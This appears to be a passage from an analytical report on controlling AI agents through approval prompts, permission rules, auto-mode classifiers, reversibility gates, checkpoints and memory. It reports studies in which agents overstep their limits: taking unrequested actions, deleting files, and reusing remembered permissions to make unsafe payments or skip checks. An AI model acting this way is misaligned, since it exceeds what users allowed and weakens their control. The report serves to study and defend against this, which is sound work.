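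Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify a change in the default settings. The testers may have been careless because none of their own files were at risk, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The decline over a session may also be partly due to people who approve quickly, since they get through more prompts and are more likely to reach the fiftieth. Even so, 13.6% is very low for obviously dangerous commands, and a prompt based on the wrong quarter would look ordinary.

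An independent experiment had more favourable results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreach and spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

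These participants probably did better because they saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and had good reason to refuse several of them. They still approved four in ten of the actions nobody had requested. Thirty of the 34 allowed the agent to phone the airport, and 12 allowed it to permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Many real approval prompts are harder to judge. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. In one example, the user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt displayed a dense shell script. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites earlier research showing that displaying a request doesn't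 ensure people understand it. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up on reviewing prompts because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

### Rules and automatic checks

A user can avoid repeated prompts by setting rules in advance. Yan tested this with another 35 people, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When prompted about overreach, they approved 67% of it, compared with 40% among people who had no rules, and they blocked only about 40% of all overreach. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already done the checking. The rules also didn't reliably save effort, counting the time spent setting them.

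Claude Code used to ask before each action by default, but since August 2026 new sessions on most individual and team plans start in auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with a check by the classifier. Read-only tools run without this check, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review those through version control. For everything else, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

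In Anthropic's own tests, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. In one case, a developer had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. An automated reviewer can therefore interpret a request too broadly, just like the agent it is checking. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

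### Asking only before actions that are hard to undo

Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility classes give a simple way to cut the number of prompts. Their default gate, a check that runs before each tool call, prompts the user to approve any action in R2, R3 or R4. For R0 and R1, where nothing changes or the agent can restore the earlier state, the user's existing settings still apply. In the quarterly-report job, if those settings allow reading files and editing the report folder, only the email triggers a prompt.

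Waghmare and Sufi drafted their classes with AI assistance, in a public registry of tools. A company that deploys an agent can override a class if it records a reason, but it can't lower the class of a disclosure. If the company lowers a file edit to R1 by saving a copy first, the software has to confirm that the copy exists before the edit goes ahead. Otherwise, the original class applies. The gate treats an unrecognised tool as R4 unless the tool's maker has supplied labels that the company trusts.

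Waghmare and Sufi compared their classes with ones derived from the tool makers' labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive". For 61 of 481 tools, the two sources disagreed about whether the agent should ask for approval. In 20 cases the makers' labels would have let the agent act where the registry required approval, and in the other 41 the registry would have let it act where the labels required approval. Neither source is a reliable standard, so the comparison shows how much depends on who writes the label, but not who is right.

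Classing a tool too high gives the user needless prompts, but classing it too low lets an irreversible action run without one. If a prompt takes eight seconds and a wrongly sent report leads to ten hours of apologies, that one mistake takes as much time as 4,500 needless prompts. This is a good reason to class doubtful tools high, up to the point where the extra prompts make people stop reading them.

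The number of prompts the gate saves depends on the work. Waghmare and Sufi applied it to records of 1,209 ordinary runs from two benchmarks, with 8,761 tool calls in total. It would have produced 1,904 prompts, or about 1.6 per run, which is 78% fewer than prompting before every call. But a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have produced 1,895. Few of the changes in those runs counted as restorable, so the finer classes didn't reduce the number of prompts. In the quarterly report, by contrast, 34 of the 35 steps that change something are restorable, so the gate would cut 35 prompts to one.

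### Stopping when something is missing

The "informed abstention" that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose looks at whether the next action is justified, as well as what it could damage. An agent should pause in three situations:

- **Missing specification.** The tool requires information that the user hasn't given. For Sarah's $500 bonus, the payroll tool also needs an employee number and a reason, so the agent asks for exactly those.
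- **Unverified state.** The agent can't confirm something its next step relies on, such as whether a server has restarted. It makes one limited check, and hands the matter to a person if that doesn't settle it.
- **Missing authority.** The action makes a commitment or a serious change that the user hasn't clearly approved. The agent states what it is about to do and asks.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built these checks into the software that runs the tools, so they apply even if the agent has misunderstood its instructions. Before a tool runs, the software checks for empty required fields, and a separate copy of GPT-4o reads the conversation and judges whether the user has approved the action. Another check queries the system up to five times to confirm its state.

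They tested this on models from seven families, using their 144 simulated scenarios. The checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of the 120 hazardous actions. The agents carried out 75% to 92% of the 24 actions the user had already approved without needless friction. GPT-4o completed 22 of these approved actions with the checks in place, up from one when a written instruction told it to be careful. Llama 3.1 8B completed 18, down from 22 with no safeguards.

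The comparison with the written instruction isn't quite fair, because the agents in the runs with software checks were also told not to ask again once the user had said yes. That sentence may account for much of the improvement in usability, and it would have been easy to add to the other runs.

Rates like these look less comfortable over a long run. If each result were independent of the others, they would add up as follows.

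| Actions of each kind in the run | Chance that at least one hazardous action goes unblocked | Chance that every approved action goes through smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9–12.5% | 75–92% |
| 5 | 38–49% | 24–66% |
| 10 | 61–74% | 6–43% |
| 20 | 85–93% | 0.3–19% |

The middle column probably overstates the danger. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the unblocked cases to agents that stopped on their own before calling a tool, which their scoring didn't count as a block. If that explains all of them, no harmful action went ahead. The last column is also uncertain, because it covers only 24 approved actions and a single scenario moves the rate by four percentage points. Results within one run are also unlikely to be independent, since an agent that misjudges one approval will tend to misjudge similar ones.

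The checks might not stop the agent from sending the wrong quarterly report. By step 40 the agent has a recipient, a subject and an attachment, so no required field is empty. The report file exists, so its state is easy to verify. The manager asked for the report to go to clients, and the model judging whether she approved could reasonably count that request as approval.

### When permission outlives the task

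Approval rules can also fail when an agent remembers an old permission and applies it to something else. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep notes between sessions. In the first session, the agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note about the user.

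The researchers then gave the note to the same model in a new session, with a task that had much higher stakes. A model rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, giving the chores a median of 2 and the new tasks a median of 9. In 200 of the new tasks, looking at the files or records revealed a reason to consult the user before going ahead. The table shows how often agents went ahead without consulting the user.

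| Model | Everyday tasks, no memory | Everyday tasks, with note | Coding tasks, no memory | Coding tasks, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 79.0% | 0.6% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 57.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 39.1% | 5.5% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 16.1% | 1.3% | 15.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 4.8% | 0.4% | 5.0% |

All these agents also had an instruction to be careful with irreversible actions. In one case, a note from a clean-up job led an agent to send a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The notes even led agents to skip safety checks that they could have run without bothering the user. In another 100 tasks that tested for these skipped checks, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 again took far more unsafe actions with notes than without.

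The agent misread a permission that the user meant for one chore and recorded it as a permanent one. Between 69% and 94% of the notes from the five Claude models stated a standing rule. Given a transcript of the first session instead of a note, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less often in most tests, but still far more often than without memory. Careful wording doesn't solve the problem, because notes that looked narrow led to nearly as many unsafe actions as the broadest ones.

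Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to expose this failure and loaded the note automatically every time, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. The newest models in the table were also much less prone to it. But the manager may never see the note, so she could tell an agent in March not to check with her about deleting old drafts and discover in November that it has emailed her clients without asking. Liang and colleagues suggest storing each permission with its scope, and having the software ask the user before the agent does anything irreversible based on a remembered preference. The software's check would work even if the agent misremembers what the user said.

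### Drafts, checkpoints and test copies

Approval happens before an action, while checkpoints let the agent act and make it easier to undo the action afterwards. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds every change an agent makes in a separate layer and leaves the real files alone until the user accepts the result. It also saves the state after every command and shows the agent which files that command changed. Because going back to a saved state can't undo the agent having read a password, YoloFS requires the user's approval before the agent opens sensitive files.

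Ordinary version control offers less protection. Git doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has set it to ignore, and it keeps its history in a folder that the agent can delete.

Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. With YoloFS, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of them. In the other three, the agents left the changes for the user to find in the final review because the changes seemed to fit the goal. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as agents with the usual safeguards (99%) and needed the user less.

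A misreading resembles the three failures more than the eight successes. An agent that wrongly takes the manager to mean July to September will check its changes and find that they match that reading. The final review then resembles one very large permission prompt, and a user who accepts the changes without reading them also accepts the misreading.

Returning to a checkpoint also undoes every later step, including those the misreading didn't affect. Suppose half of steps 6 to 39 deal with layout, which the misreading doesn't affect, and alternate with steps on the figures, which it spoils. Returning to the checkpoint after step 5 throws away 17 good steps along with the 17 bad ones. If the agent does all the layout first, a checkpoint after step 22 preserves it. Checkpoints are therefore more useful when the agent first finishes the parts that rest on no assumption, although the manager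 then has to wait longer to see any figures.

A test copy protects the original only if the agent can't reach the original. In the PocketOS case, it could.

### Scheduled reviews and delayed sending

A scheduled review gives the manager a reason to look at the draft, though it doesn't tell her that anything is wrong. If she checks after steps 10, 20, 30 and 39, and has a 50% chance of spotting the wrong months each time, the misreading wastes about 14 steps on average instead of 34. The chance that she misses it all four times is about 6%, compared with 50% for a single review at the end. These figures assume that the reviews are independent. But if the draft never names the months, she will probably miss the problem at step 30 for the same reason she missed it at step 10.

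Delayed sending gives her time to check the report after the agent has finished. Some email programs hold messages for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel them, and Railway's 48-hour window does the same for deleted storage. The delay has to last until she can look. A 30-second hold is useless to a manager in a two-hour meeting, while a hold until the next morning lets her read the report first. If she reads it and misses the error in the months, the wrong report still goes out, only later.

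The delay can do harm when timing matters, such as when clients need the figures before a meeting. The delay also works better with a notice that the message is waiting, because otherwise nobody is prompted to stop a mistaken message before it goes out.

### The quarterly report under three regimes

The manager could approve every step, approve only the email, or approve nothing and rely on checkpoints. To compare these, suppose the agent misreads one request in ten, and that she loses ten hours if a wrong report goes out. Catching the mistake beforehand takes her ten minutes, because the agent does most of the rework.

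Suppose she approves every step. At Yan's eight seconds each, 40 prompts take her a little over five minutes, but approving becomes a habit and she catches only one misreading in ten. If she approves only the email, she spends two minutes on that decision and catches eight in ten. All these numbers except the eight seconds are invented.

| Regime | Her effort on each report | Worst outcome | Average cost to her per report |
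|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 5 minutes, spread over the whole run | Clients get the wrong figures after 40 approvals | 59 minutes |
| Approve only the email | 2 minutes at the end | Clients get the wrong figures after one approval | 15 minutes |
| Approve nothing, keep checkpoints | None | Clients get the wrong figures and nobody has looked | 60 minutes |

The worst outcome is essentially the same in all three regimes, so the comparison depends on how often each one prevents it. With these numbers, approving every step is hardly better than having no approvals. To match the single prompt, she would have to catch about 86% of misreadings that way, which an attentive user might do. She could also notice a misreading at step 6 instead of step 40, which would save most of the agent's work. But she would have to stay at her desk throughout, so she would be delegating very little.

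The 80% figure for the single prompt is justified only if the prompt states the dates, as in "Send sales figures for 1 July to 30 September to 12 clients?" Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian similarly want an approval request to name the specific action and its key details. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

The third regime becomes much safer if the agent has no way to send email. It then leaves a draft, and the worst it can do is waste its own time and some of the manager's. For a job with only one irreversible step, it may be best to combine checkpoints with a block on that step, since the manager has to open the draft to send it anyway.

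### What approval cannot catch

Every action in steps 6 to 39 is correct in form. Asking about permission doesn't help here, because the agent has permission but doesn't have the right months.

The more selective systems don't require separate approval for these steps. Under the reversibility gate, the steps need no approval beyond the user's normal settings, and auto mode lets edits inside a project run without a check. Both rules are sensible for preventing permanent damage, but they don't reduce wasted work, which seems to be most of the harm from misreadings in supervised programming. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* ran into a similar limit when agents did more than they were asked while staying within the permissions the practitioners had set.

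A stricter approval gate would only add requests that the manager should approve. To avoid losing the work in those steps, the manager has to see the months in the draft before the agent has built much on them.
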